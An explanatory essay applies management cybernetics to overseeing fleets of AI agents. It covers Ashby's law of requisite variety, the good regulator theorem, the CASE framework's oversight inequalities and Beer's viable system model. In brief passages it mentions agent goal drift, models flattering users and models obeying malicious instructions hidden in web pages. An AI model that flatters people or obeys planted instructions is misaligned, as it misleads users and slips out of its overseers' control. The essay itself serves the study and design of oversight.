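# Management cybernetics as a source of design principles for AI agent systems

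## What is management cybernetics, and why do builders of AI agents cite it?

Management cybernetics applies the theory of regulation and communication to organisations. Stafford Beer, a British operational researcher and consultant, founded it in the late 1950s on the work of the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. It studies how a firm, a ministry or any other body with many half-independent parts keeps itself in working order when nobody at the centre can follow everything the parts do. For decades its readers were managers, consultants and a fairly small circle of academics. Since 2025, people who build AI agents have been citing it too, because their problem looks much the same. They have many half-independent agents and too few people to watch them.

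### Agents and what goes wrong with them

An agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools and memory, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. In a coding agent, for example, the model proposes a command, and a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, runs it and adds the result to the model's context (the text it works from). This cycle repeats, sometimes thousands of times. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) gives the usual equation, "Agent = Model + Harness", and acknowledges that this is a very wide definition. It starts from the difficulty of trusting a language model, which can give different output on different runs and lacks the background that its user takes for granted.

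A multi-agent system consists of several agents working on a shared task or in a shared environment. Often one agent or program, the orchestrator, divides the work among the others and combines their results, though some systems do without one. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), which proposes such systems as a tool for social science, notes that the agents need some way to align their goals and resolve conflicts. For example, suppose an orchestrator tells one agent to rename a function and another to add a feature that calls it. If the new feature uses the old name, each agent's work would pass a check on its own, but the combined program would not run.

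Individual agents also fail, and *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) describes several ways this happens. One is goal drift. As the context fills up with intermediate results and error messages, the original instruction has less and less influence, and the agent ends up working on whatever makes the next test pass. In the paper's example, an agent assigned to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models ends up comparing prompting tricks, though each step along the way was reasonable. Another is feedback blindness, where a test fails and the failure report goes into the context, but the agent produces the same plan again. Early errors can also carry through many later steps unnoticed. And some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database, are hard or impossible to reverse.

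The usual safeguard is to have a person check the work, but the volume of work agents produce makes this difficult. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents inside companies, cites practitioners who concede that human review breaks down at the speed and scale at which agents operate. They want machines to handle most cases while people set the limits and answer for the consequences. But for high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human overseers who can interpret what a system does, intervene and override it. Other agents could do the checking, but someone would still have to check those agents.

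### Ashby, Beer and the fortunes of their science

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948. It is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system compares its actual state with its target state and uses the difference to correct itself. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room. Cyberneticians call such a system a regulator, their term for anything that acts to keep a quantity within acceptable bounds despite disturbances.

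Ashby (1903–1972) came to the study of regulation through his work on the brain. In the late 1940s he built the homeostat, a machine of four linked units. When a disturbance pushed it out of balance, it changed its internal connections at random until it found a stable arrangement. He drew a general theory from such devices in *Design for a Brain* (1952) and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The second book contains the law of requisite variety, a theorem on how a regulator's range of responses limits how far it can narrow the range of outcomes; for example, a thermostat that can only switch on the heating cannot cool a room in a heatwave.

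Beer (1926–2002), a Londoner, left a philosophy degree for the army, where he took up operational research. In 1956 he joined United Steel and persuaded management to fund a department of operations research and cybernetics, which he headed and which had a Ferranti Pegasus computer. He published *Cybernetics and Management* in 1959. He then ran a consultancy, worked in publishing and, from 1970, consulted independently. In 1971 Chile's socialist government asked him to help manage the nationalised part of the economy, but the 1973 coup cut the project short. He set out his main theory, the viable system model, in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). It consists of five functions that he believed any self-maintaining organisation must have: operations, coordination, internal control, outlook on the environment and the future, and policy.

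Cybernetics lost its place as a general science, and control engineering, computer science and artificial intelligence took over much of its subject matter under their own names. Marc-André Pigeon reports that critics found Beer's writings on management cybernetics opaque and hard to apply, and that this helped keep them on the margins of both universities and management. His abstract appears in the centenary conference programme published by Metaphorum (2026), an association of Beer's followers. Beer wrote *Diagnosing the System* (1985) partly to answer such criticism. His books were also scarce and expensive, and still are.

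Beer's centenary brought a good deal of attention. Metaphorum's *100 Years of Stafford Beer* (2026) announced three days of meetings in Manchester in September, and on the first day the association launched a free volume of essays edited by Angela Espinosa, Markus Schwaninger and José Pérez-Ríos. According to the volume's summary, reprinted in INDEP's *New Book Celebrates Centenary Of Stafford Beer’s Birth, Cybernetic Theories And Legacy* (2026), Beer has become widely recognized since his death. David Teece, an economist known for his work on how firms adapt, wrote in his conference abstract that Beer's revival may be "one of the quiet intellectual stories of the AI era" because, he argues, software now lets a firm encode and audit functions that Beer could only draw.

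The same summary calls Beer's model the strongest organisation theory available, but praise from admirers at a birthday celebration is poor evidence of influence. In his keynote abstract for the event, Louis Klein complained that the field had an instrument for diagnosing organisations but had rarely used it on itself.

### The advocates' case

Many builders came to cybernetics by recognising its ideas in existing work on agents. Kellogg (2026), in *Viable Systems*, recounts that he built an agent named Strix without really knowing what he was doing, and only afterwards found that Beer's model explained it. odysseus0z (2026), in *Harness Engineering Is Cybernetics*, read an OpenAI article about harnesses and recognised the pattern of James Watt's governor, which from the 1780s adjusted a steam valve that a worker had previously turned by hand. The worker's job became designing the governor,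 much as a programmer's job is becoming to design the harness.

Others started from the theory. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) drew on Ashby and Beer to argue that a robust system needs a layer that plans for change as well as units that do the work. It also argued that maintaining spare capacity to respond takes resources, so efficiency and flexibility trade off against each other. Metaphorum's *Cybernetic Leadership for AI Agents* (2025) proposed Beer's model as a framework for keeping autonomous systems in line with human oversight, and the *Viable System Generator* is an attempt to run an agent on that model.

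Recognition is weak evidence, though. Kellogg thinks the model also explains people, organisations and the biosphere. A model that fits all of those would probably have fitted Strix even if he had built it quite differently.

Wang and colleagues make the most systematic case for cybernetics. They argue that builders of agents have found useful parts and combined them by trial and error, but cannot answer questions that a mature engineering discipline would treat as basic, such as under what conditions a long-running agent stays on its task, or what it should do when its surroundings are more complicated than anything it can represent. They regard cybernetics as the science the field is missing. They follow the example of Qian Xuesen, the Chinese engineer who asked how to make reliable systems out of unreliable components, which language models certainly are. The core of their paper matches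 six ideas from classical cybernetics with six principles for agents.

| Idea in cybernetics | Principle for agents | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The result of each action must shape the next one | After a failed test, the harness rejects any edit that comes without a diagnosis |
| Requisite variety | An agent needs enough distinct actions, and enough distinct internal states, for its surroundings | Tools for managing software packages as well as for editing text |
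| Homeostasis (keeping vital quantities in bounds) | A fast loop holds the goal steady, and a slow loop revises it if failures persist | Regular reminders of the specification, with a trigger for rethinking it |
| The black box | Prior knowledge of the surroundings is a hypothesis to check | Read-only probes before any command that changes something |
| Second-order cybernetics (the observer is part of the system) | An agent must monitor its own reasoning | An alarm when searches keep returning to the same cluster of papers |
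| Channel capacity | Only information that helps future decisions should stay in the context | A short account of a failed attempt in place of the full log |

The paper derives three aims from these six: reliability, running indefinitely and self-improvement. It then works through three uses: writing code, operating a computer and doing research. Its argument rests on Wiener, Ashby, Claude Shannon and Heinz von Foerster, and not on Beer, so it is the wrong paper to cite in support of the viable system model.

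The matches vary in quality. Feedback is nearly literal, since a test suite and a harness that feeds back its results form a control loop. The fifth match is looser. Von Foerster argued that an observer's own way of seeing shapes the system under observation, and an alarm for repeated actions, though useful, barely depends on that idea. Yet Wang and colleagues emphasize this principle most. They hold that current systems lack such monitoring across all three uses, and they rate it the best value of any measure they discuss. Both are factual claims about existing systems, but the paper supports them with reasoning and illustrative failures, not a survey or a trial.

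The paper addresses the objection that none of this is new. It grants that many of the practices already exist and counts the fit as evidence in its favour, because a science ought to explain why working methods work. That argument is reasonable but limited, since a good vocabulary will also fit existing practice after the fact. The paper's better reply is that the principles yield specific recommendations that could turn out false. Some are specific, such as requiring a dry run and a person's approval before an agent runs a destructive command, however confident the model is, but an engineer who had never heard of cybernetics would want the same. The paper supports its case with argument and worked examples, and its main text reports no experiment.

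In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) use Beer's work to examine how a few companies' products came to define what people expect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a general competence comparable to a human's. They point out that Beer asked whether a system can survive, adapt and stay governable, rather than whether it is clever. In their view, today's models are strong in operations, the first of his five functions, and weak in the other four. They attribute flattery of the user to a weak policy function, and hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, to a poor link between internal control and the outlook on the outside world. Models that follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, they argue, lack coordination and internal control.

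Fletcher and Khan apply the same reading to the developers. A company can build a very capable system and still be too slow to govern it, under too much commercial pressure to pause, or too opaque to explain what it has made. Their support here includes documentary histories of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and they clearly label their hypotheses as such. They take OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable systems, within about a year of setting it up as the clearest sign that the dominant approach puts benchmark scores ahead of viability. They may be right, but the departing leaders blamed product pressure, which explains the episode without Beer's model. The histories provide evidence about the companies but very little about whether his model is right, and Fletcher and Khan offer no experiment either. The model is more useful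 to them as a list of awkward questions that an auditor could ask: who coordinates the agents, who monitors the outside world, and which alarm can interrupt routine business.

### What would count as guidance

A vocabulary can be useful because it lets people in different trades compare problems, and it may prompt someone to look in a place they would have skipped. Design guidance must also be testable, which requires three things: it specifies what to measure, some possible result would count against it, and it recommends something that competent engineers would not do anyway. The last condition may seem harsh, since ordinary advice can be good. Without it, however, we would credit cybernetics with practices that engineers already follow, such as making backups, reviewing code and asking before deleting things.

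One recommendation from Wang and colleagues narrowly passes. Every 20 to 50 steps, a coding agent's harness should remind it of the original specification and list each requirement as done, in progress, not started or broken. If the same requirements stay broken for a set number of consecutive checkpoints, the agent should stop patching and either reformulate the goal or call a person. An experimenter could run the same agent on the same long tasks with and without this stopping rule, and count how many of the original requirements the finished program meets. The advice would have failed if the rule made no difference or if agents used it to drop hard requirements. Forcing a revision of the goal after repeated failure is less obvious than reminding an agent of its task, which is common sense, and Wang and colleagues report that few systems do it. They don't specify the number of checkpoints,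 so a tester would have to fix it in advance to prevent any bad result from being blamed on the wrong number.

Fletcher and Khan's account of hallucination fails. It advises repairing the link between internal control and the outlook on the world, but it doesn't specify which parts of a language model, or of the software around it, perform those two functions, so an engineer would not know what to measure. The account could also explain any result, since one could say that a change had improved the link if hallucinations fell and had missed it if they did not. The practical step closest to the diagnosis is to check a model's statements against outside sources, which engineers already do.

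## What does the law of requisite variety prove, and what can a designer compute from it?

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit on what a regulator with few responses can achieve. It is the part of cybernetics that has a short proof, and people who apply the field to AI agents rely on it heavily. Variety is Ashby's measure of complexity, the number of distinguishable states a system can take, or the logarithm of that number. The proof depends on an assumption that recent users of the law tend to leave out and that often fails for AI agents.

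### Ashby's table

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats regulation as a game. One player, D (for disturbance), chooses a row of a table. The other player, R (for regulator), sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet contains the outcome. To exclude tables that make the game trivial for R, Ashby considered only those in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In such a table, the same move against two disturbances always gives two different outcomes, so R cannot hold the outcome constant by repeating one move. Here is a table of this kind, with six disturbances, three responses and letters for the outcomes.

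| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x |
| 2 | x | v | z |
| 3 | w | x | u |
| 4 | y | u | v |
| 5 | v | y | w |
| 6 | u | z | y |

Suppose R's only goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as low as possible. Against disturbance 1, R can get x from column γ. Because γ contains only one x, R must use another column to get x against disturbance 2, and the third column to get it against disturbance 3. R has then used all three columns, so disturbance 4 must produce a new outcome. Each outcome can occur for at most three disturbances, so six disturbances leave at least two outcomes. In general, the number of distinct outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

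This is a minimum, and R may do worse. In the table above, R can reach it by choosing x for the first three disturbances and y for the rest. Ashby's example has nine disturbances and three responses, so the minimum is three outcomes, but even the best choice of responses leaves five.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction: log(outcomes) ≥ log(D) − log(R). In base 2, the unit is the bit, which is one yes-or-no distinction.

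Suppose that agents produce eight kinds of fault and a reviewer can only approve or reject their work. Suppose also that Ashby's condition holds, so each fault does a different kind of damage if approved and leaves a different gap if rejected. At least 8/2 = 4 outcomes then remain, or 3 − 1 = 2 bits. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can produce it for at most one fault, so at most two of the eight faults can end in it. The reviewer can raise that limit only with more responses, not more effort or skill. Extra responses could include returning the work with a specific correction or withdrawing one of the agent's permissions, and the reviewer would need at least eight responses in total to bring every fault to the acceptable outcome.

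Wang and colleagues point out that a small set of tools may give an agent more variety than a large one if the agent can freely combine its tools. For example, ten commands in sequences of three make 1,000 possible responses. Wang and colleagues add that a bigger repertoire takes the agent more effort to search.

### One response for many faults

A few pages after the proof, Ashby relaxed his condition to let one response give the same outcome for up to k disturbances. Each outcome can then cover up to R × k disturbances, so the floor falls to D/(Rk). With eight faults, two responses and k = 4, the floor is 8/(2 × 4) = 1. Two responses are then enough if each handles a different four faults.

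Suppose a coding agent makes four kinds of fault that show up before its work goes live and four that show up afterwards. A stop button handles the early faults, and a rollback button, which restores the previous version, handles the late ones. Either button leaves the last good version in service. The overseer needs to know only whether the change has gone live, not which of the four faults occurred.

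An overseer does not always need a separate response for each fault an agent can produce. A button that returns the system to a safe state can handle even faults that nobody has listed, as long as it brings them to that state too. Wang and colleagues state the law as a theorem that complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment, but they leave out Ashby's condition. Without that condition the theorem is false, since a single button that brings eight faults to one safe state is a counterexample. Principia Cybernetica Web's online reference page, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, makes a different error. Its headline version is that a control system with more actions can compensate for more perturbations. Ashby proved only a limit, and adding ten buttons that do nothing useful would not make a regulator more capable.

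The value of k depends on the kind of fault. Rollback restores files, but it cannot make a leaked password secret again. Stopping an agent can also do damage. If it halts halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, both copies may be unusable. The value of k also depends on which outcomes the owner counts as the same. If the owner accepts only a correctly finished task, stopping the agent never produces an acceptable outcome.

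A designer can measure k by introducing each known fault in a test copy of the system, triggering the same response each time and recording where the system ends up. Repeating this for every response produces Ashby's table for a real system, from which the designer can read off the best achievable result without the formula. The formula is more useful earlier, as a rough check when the designer knows how many faults and responses there are but not how they combine.

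The number of faults also depends on who counts them. Ashby accepted that observers of a large system will draw different distinctions and so describe different behaviour. One engineer may count eight faults where another counts eighty, which would change D/R tenfold even though the system is the same.

### Frequencies and channels

Counting gives a daily fault and a once-a-year fault the same weight. Ashby also proved a version of the law that accounts for frequency by using entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty. In this version, H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − H(R), where H(E), H(D) and H(R) are the entropies of the outcomes, disturbances and responses. K, like log k, is an allowance for variety that the situation absorbs without any change of response.

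Eight equally common faults have an entropy of 3 bits. If one of them makes up 93% of cases and the other seven 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.56 bits, because guessing the most common fault would nearly always be right. Entropy doesn't measure how bad an outcome is, so a designer who relies on it could choose a very simple overseer even though one of the rare faults may delete the customer database.

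The entropy version also means that a regulator's capacity to pass on information limits how much it can regulate. Ashby set an exercise about a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him for eight hours a day, each sending 60 letters a minute at 2 bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day against 10 million, so the reports can carry about 6% of the enemy's variety. Similarly, a reviewer who gives one yes-or-no answer a minute sends at most 60 bits an hour. It is harder for a designer to work out how much variety the reviewer faces, because nobody supplies that figure for a fleet of agents as Ashby did for the enemy, and much of what agents do needs no response.

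### Can the law be wrong?

Ashby stated that his theorem concerns possible arrangements of a rectangular table and "owes nothing to experiment", so no new machine could break it. He considered it trite in simple cases, such as a photographer who needs twenty camera settings for twenty subjects that differ in distance and exposure. He expected it to be useful in cases too complex for intuition, and gave the example of Hitler's control over Germany, which by the law amounted to exactly one man-power. He added that the future would have to test this, which is an odd thing to say about a consequence of pure arithmetic. The example also seems to me to ignore his own k, since one order to an army can settle many matters at once.

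Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to miss options. The stop button is a good example. But a tautology can still be useful. No trial is needed to show that ten pigeons can't fit into nine holes without sharing, but the fact helps someone building a pigeon loft. A trial can test whether a particular system meets the law's conditions, which are that the regulator can tell the disturbances apart and that no single response settles several of them.

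### The good regulator theorem

Advocates of cybernetics often pair requisite variety with a theorem about models. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) said the theorem made model-making compulsory, whereas designers had regarded it as optional. The theorem does not support the advice that *The CASE Framework* draws from it, though the advice may be good. *The CASE Framework* argues that an overseer must contain a model of the agents, so supervisors should work from structured summaries of each agent's intentions, permitted range and deviations instead of raw logs.

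In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and response together determine the outcome. The best regulator gives the outcomes the lowest entropy, meaning that it makes them as predictable as possible. All its responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcomes more predictable by shifting towards the response with the more common outcome. A designer can therefore discard all but one response to each event without making the outcomes less predictable, so the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model of the system.

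This sense of "model" is so weak that a rule to approve work that passes its tests and reject work that fails would qualify. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that some equally good regulators are not models even in this sense, but called them unnecessarily complex.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the title and summary of the original good regulator paper might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He pointed out that a regulator would count as a model even if it just copied its input to its output. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

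Wentworth then worked out when a regulator must build a model. It has to make the best possible decisions while storing as little as it can. Its information has to arrive in two parts, so that it must carry something over from the first. The later part must select among enough different tasks that any difference in the probabilities the regulator assigns to the system's states would change the best decision in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what it stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system, given the earlier information. A coding agent that must condense a long log before the user decides what to ask next is in roughly this position, although no real agent decides perfectly or stores the bare minimum. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original result to systems in which chance also affects the outcome.

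*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. The paper counts something as a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its environment stay within acceptable bounds forever. An observer can then always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. For each internal state of the regulator, the observer defines the belief as the set of environment states that can occur with it while the bounds are maintained.

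However, the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which does its job but has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. A rollback button is much closer to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues explicitly reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must begin by building a model.

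*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative result about AI agents. It proves that an experimenter can recover an agent's world model from its choices alone. A world model here is a set of estimated probabilities for what will follow each action in each state. The experimenter offers the agent a series of either-or goals, and the agent's choices show which alternatives are easier to achieve. The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, which the agent can see in full and where every state can be reached. The agent must also handle goals of up to n successive steps, and its chance of success at each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

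If the true probability of a result is P, the error in the recovered figure is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where n is the number of steps in the goals and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible performance. For example, if P is one half and δ is 10%, goals of 51 steps fix the probability to within about 0.11, and goals of 201 steps to within about 0.05. This bound holds however the developers trained or built the agent.

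The result does not hold for agents that consider only the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover anything useful from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind. An oversight filter that passes or blocks the next command may be such an agent, in which case their theorem gives no reason to think that it needs a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the positive result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

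A 2026 notice from the research group JOPRO, *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A*, describes an article by Bradly Alicea and colleagues that recasts the 1970 version as a possible approach to building world models. In their abstract, they concede that some physical systems challenge the idea of a tight match between regulator and system when conditions are irregular or unfamiliar.

### The CASE framework's inequalities

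*The CASE Framework* makes the most ambitious practical claim for requisite variety. It says that the law turns the duty of human oversight into an engineering condition that can be tested with two inequalities, and that a company should refuse to deploy its agents if it finds a shortfall.

One inequality is H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the entropy of the overseer's responses, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour left for someone who knows the overseer's responses.

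No overseer can fail this test. The right-hand side is the mutual information of A and O, the amount that either one reveals about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(O) − H(O|A), which can't exceed H(O) because H(O|A) is never negative. If a reviewer approves everything, H(O) is zero and the decisions reveal nothing about the agents, so the inequality is 0 ≥ 0. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin passes by a wider margin, 1 ≥ 0.

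Ashby's entropy proof suggests a repair, which is to put the mutual information on the left side of the inequality. A company that tolerates at most h bits of variation in outcomes needs the mutual information of A and O to be at least H(A) − K − h, where K is again the variety that the situation absorbs by itself. With eight equally likely faults, no absorption and a tolerance of 1 bit, the requirement is 2 bits. The reviewer who approves everything and the coin-tosser both score zero and fail. A reviewer with four responses, who reliably uses each for a different pair of faults, scores 2 bits and passes. Passing doesn't prove that the oversight is good, because the four responses might be the wrong ones.

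The framework's other inequality is human variety × gain ≥ agent variety, and it must hold at peak load. The gain covers everything that helps a reviewer handle more variety, including automated triage, summaries, tiered escalation and AI assistance. Unlike the entropy condition, this is a condition that a system can fail to meet. If variety means a count of kinds, and the gain is the number of faults that one response can settle, the inequality is Ashby's relaxed bound for a single outcome. The two-button example then just satisfies the inequality, because 2 × 4 = 8.

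The company could measure agent variety by listing possible faults, at a level of detail fixed in advance, and human variety by counting the distinct responses open to the reviewer. The gain is harder to estimate. The company could introduce half of the listed faults, with all the review tools running, and count how many each response settles. It could then use that figure to predict whether any of the remaining faults will get through, and test that prediction. Without a separate estimate of the gain, the company might infer that it is high because nothing has gone wrong yet, and then no evidence could count against the inequality.

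Cases handled per hour is a measure of capacity rather than variety. If a reviewer clears 30 cases an hour and triage settles nine cases in ten, the team can handle 300 an hour. That figure is useful for planning reviewers' workload, but 300 copies of the same fault are a heavy load with almost no variety. A triage system that wrongly discards serious cases would raise the figure while making oversight worse.

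*The CASE Framework* also argues that unaided human oversight fails as a matter of mathematics, because agent variety grows combinatorially while human variety is fixed. But a reviewer who approves or rejects each agent's work separately also gains variety as agents are added. Ten agents with eight possible faults each have over a billion combinations of faults (30 bits), and the reviewer has 1,024 combinations of responses (10 bits). This ratio of three to one, measured in bits, is the same as for a single agent. More agents do take more of the reviewer's time, and some faults arise only from the way agents interact. Those are good reasons to worry about large fleets, but neither follows from Ashby's theorem.

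The framework comes with three evidence studies, and none of them measures the quantities in the inequality:

- One study sorted 62 documented failures by the layer of control that could have interrupted them. Human oversight was the primary layer in two.
- Another examined the documentation of 22 software tools, and found that 36% of them fully described at least one oversight mechanism.
- A third scored 35 deployments from public accounts and placed all of them in the lowest band of maturity.

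The main result of the failure study is that 82% of the failures involved more than one layer. This figure depends on secondary codes, which look unreliable. When models from two providers coded the incidents, on average only 17% of the secondary codes assigned by either model were assigned by both.

*The CASE Framework* says that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate precisely in production, and proposes approximating it from system records. Yet its assessment form asks companies for "variety budget calculations", and a company must compute and satisfy the inequality for every team of people and agents before it can move past the third of the five maturity levels. The worked example in the appendix calculates a maturity score but no variety budget, so a company that wanted to follow the rule on deployment would have to invent the measurement itself. To its credit, the paper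 reports predictions that failed, including one that human oversight would usually be the weakest layer.

### Available responses and used responses

Even a careful count of the buttons on a reviewer's screen can overstate what the reviewer will do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats requisite variety as one requirement. It distinguishes intrinsic variety (roughly, what a system could do) from effective variety (roughly, what it will do in practice). A system with ample power to intervene may still lose control because it acts too rarely or too late, or because its decision-making never uses that power.

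A reviewer who can approve, reject, edit or escalate has four options, which allow at most 2 bits per response. If the reviewer approves 98 of 100 requests and rejects the other two, the entropy of the actual responses is about 0.14 bits. This could mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, or that 98 of the requests were fine.

A tester can find out which by mixing known faults into sound work and checking whether the reviewer's responses change. The same test works when the reviewer is a language model acting as a judge of another system's output. Mutual information would measure how strongly the responses depend on the faults, but a reviewer who consistently approved faulty work and rejected sound work would also score very well. It is simpler and safer to report how many planted faults ended in an acceptable state and how much sound work the reviewer blocked.

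Engineers who test alarms and filters already report figures like these. The distinction between intrinsic and effective variety is more useful for deciding what to do about the faults that got through. If the reviewer had no response that would have settled a fault, the designer should add one. If the reviewer had a suitable response and did not use it, adding another option is unlikely to help, and the designer should look at the reviewer's time, information and authority. An experimenter could check this by giving some reviewers more options and others more time, and comparing how many planted faults each group lets through.

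## What does the viable system model tell a designer to build?

Beer's viable system model has five functions, which he called Systems 1 to 5, and specifies the channels that connect them. The functions are jobs rather than departments, so one person may do several of them. In the appendix to *Diagnosing the System*, which Metaphorum put online in 2022, Beer wrote that senior managers are all involved in Systems 3, 4 and 5.

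Suppose 20 coding agents maintain the software for a company's online shop. They share one codebase, and each agent looks after one component, such as search, payments or customer accounts. An orchestrator divides up the work, and two people, the owners, are responsible for the result. Beer wrote nothing about coding agents, so any application of his functions to this fleet is an interpretation.

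### How Beer arrived at five functions

In 1947 and 1948 Beer ran an army unit of 180 illiterate soldiers, all of whom a psychiatrist had graded as psychopathological. In *The Viable System Model* (1989), a reprint of a 1984 paper, he recalled that descriptions of the individual men also seemed to fit the whole unit. He looked for similar patterns in steelworks in the 1950s, and by 1960 he had mapped a mathematical model of the brain onto a company that made steel rods. Readers found the model's set theory difficult, so he replaced it with the language of the nervous system.

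In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer illustrated the model with a man running for a bus. The man's cortex (System 5) decides to run, and his heart and lungs, which are like a firm's operating divisions, work harder. The nerves that regulate them without conscious thought (Systems 2 and 3) coordinate them and monitor the strain. If the strain becomes too great, a report goes through the brain's switching centres (System 4) to the cortex, which decides to stop running.

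Critics called this an analogy. Beer replied that he had only started from analogy, and had then stated both systems formally and kept the relations that held in each. He also repeated Ashby's joke that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain if one cares only about how much space it fills and how long it lasts. The joke is a problem for Beer too, because a successful mapping shows little until someone has established that the mapped relations are the ones that matter.

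*The Heart of Enterprise* was Beer's attempt to derive the same structure without relying on the nervous system. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, describes it as a long treatise that argues from first principles, with dialogues between imaginary managers. Some of its principles are usable design rules. For example, a channel must be able to carry information faster than its sender produces it, and it must work without gaps or delays. These rules help a designer size a channel, but they don't establish that a system needs five functions. Beer conceded that he might have counted differently under another scheme, but he would not give up the top function, whatever its number, because he thought only this function gives the system an identity.

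### Why the centre cannot decide everything

Beer's case for local autonomy starts from the time managers need to share information. A manager needs an hour to tell colleagues in full what he did in the last hour. If he has ten colleagues and can see only two at a time, he needs five hours. If he can spare only ten minutes, each pair gets two minutes, and he must compress his account by 30 to 1. Beer also suggested that, judging by a company's organisation chart, the managing director would have to process far more information than one person can.

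An orchestrator that processed reports from 20 agents one at a time would have three minutes an hour for each, so the reports would have to leave out most of what happened. An agent that refers a decision to the orchestrator therefore waits for an answer based on less information than the agent already has.

Corfield's *Stafford Beer* (2023) records Beer's rule that the parts should have as much autonomy as they can have without threatening the whole. *Brain of the Firm* leaves a division free to do as it likes within three limits. The division must work within the intentions of the whole organisation, accept coordination by System 2, and submit to System 3, which may close it down for the good of the other divisions.

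The arithmetic applies better to the owners than to the orchestrator. A language model reads much faster than it writes, and a company can run several copies of an orchestrator, so an hour's work doesn't have to take an hour to explain. The owners have neither advantage. If the fleet makes 300 changes a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes 25 hours.

### Operations and coordination

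System 1 consists of the units that do the organisation's work. Beer required each unit to be a viable system in its own right, with its own management and its own dealings with the outside world. In the fleet, a unit would be an agent together with the component it looks after, and the agent would do everything from reading bug reports to releasing the fix. A fleet in which one agent plans, another writes and another tests has no such units, because none of those agents could carry on alone. A designer who follows the model would therefore divide the work by component, though many designers would divide it by stage.

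The payments agent can choose its own design and the order of its jobs, but it may not change the fleet's goals, overspend its budget or ignore shared rules. Beer approvingly reprinted a warning from the journal *Brain and Strategy* that removing a function a subsidiary needs, such as sales, may destroy its ability to operate. A payments agent that could write code but not run its own tests would be in a similar position.

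System 2, coordination, exists only to stop the units from throwing one another into oscillation. Beer's example is a division that supplies material to four others. Its output drops, and its managers are too proud or too optimistic to say so plainly. The other divisions hear rumours and build up their stocks, the finance department objects to the cost, and everyone invents rules to protect themselves. Beer wanted a plain figure for the drop to go automatically to the division's own managers, the other divisions and the corporate centre at the same time.

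Agents could do much the same to each other. Suppose the payments agent starts recording prices in pence instead of pounds. The checkout agent finds that its totals are a hundred times too large and divides them by 100. The payments agent then finds that customers are paying too little and goes back to pounds, which makes the checkout totals a hundred times too small. Each agent has responded sensibly to what it saw.

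For the fleet, System 2 could be a shared definition of every format in which components exchange data, with a program that notifies every affected agent within seconds of a proposed change. A queue would also make each agent test its work against the latest version of the codebase before adding it. System 2 may make an agent wait or hold it to an agreed format, but it has no authority over what the shop offers.

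People often provide this coordination without anyone having planned it. Beer collected scores of cases in which foremen coordinated their departments over tea or by telephone. One department adjusted its output to the stock in another, 20 miles away, within an eight-hour shift, although official measurements took at least three days. He warned that automation would remove such links, because computers don't start communicating with each other on their own. AI agents can now write to one another in plain English, but only if a designer gives them a channel for it.

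### Internal control and audit

System 3 manages current operations as a whole. It hands out resources, requires units to account for how they used them, and settles conflicts of interest between units. The orchestrator would do this for the fleet, perhaps by setting each agent's computing budget every morning. It could move budget from search to payments, or retire an agent, but it should not tell the payments agent how to write a function.

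Beer did not want System 3 to read everything. A statistical filter would group similar jobs, learn their usual results and send up a report only when the results moved outside the usual range. He also proposed three measures to replace cost as the main yardstick:

- Actuality is what a unit achieves now.
- Capability is what it could achieve now with the same resources if it really worked at it.
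- Potentiality is what it could achieve if its managers developed its resources and removed constraints.

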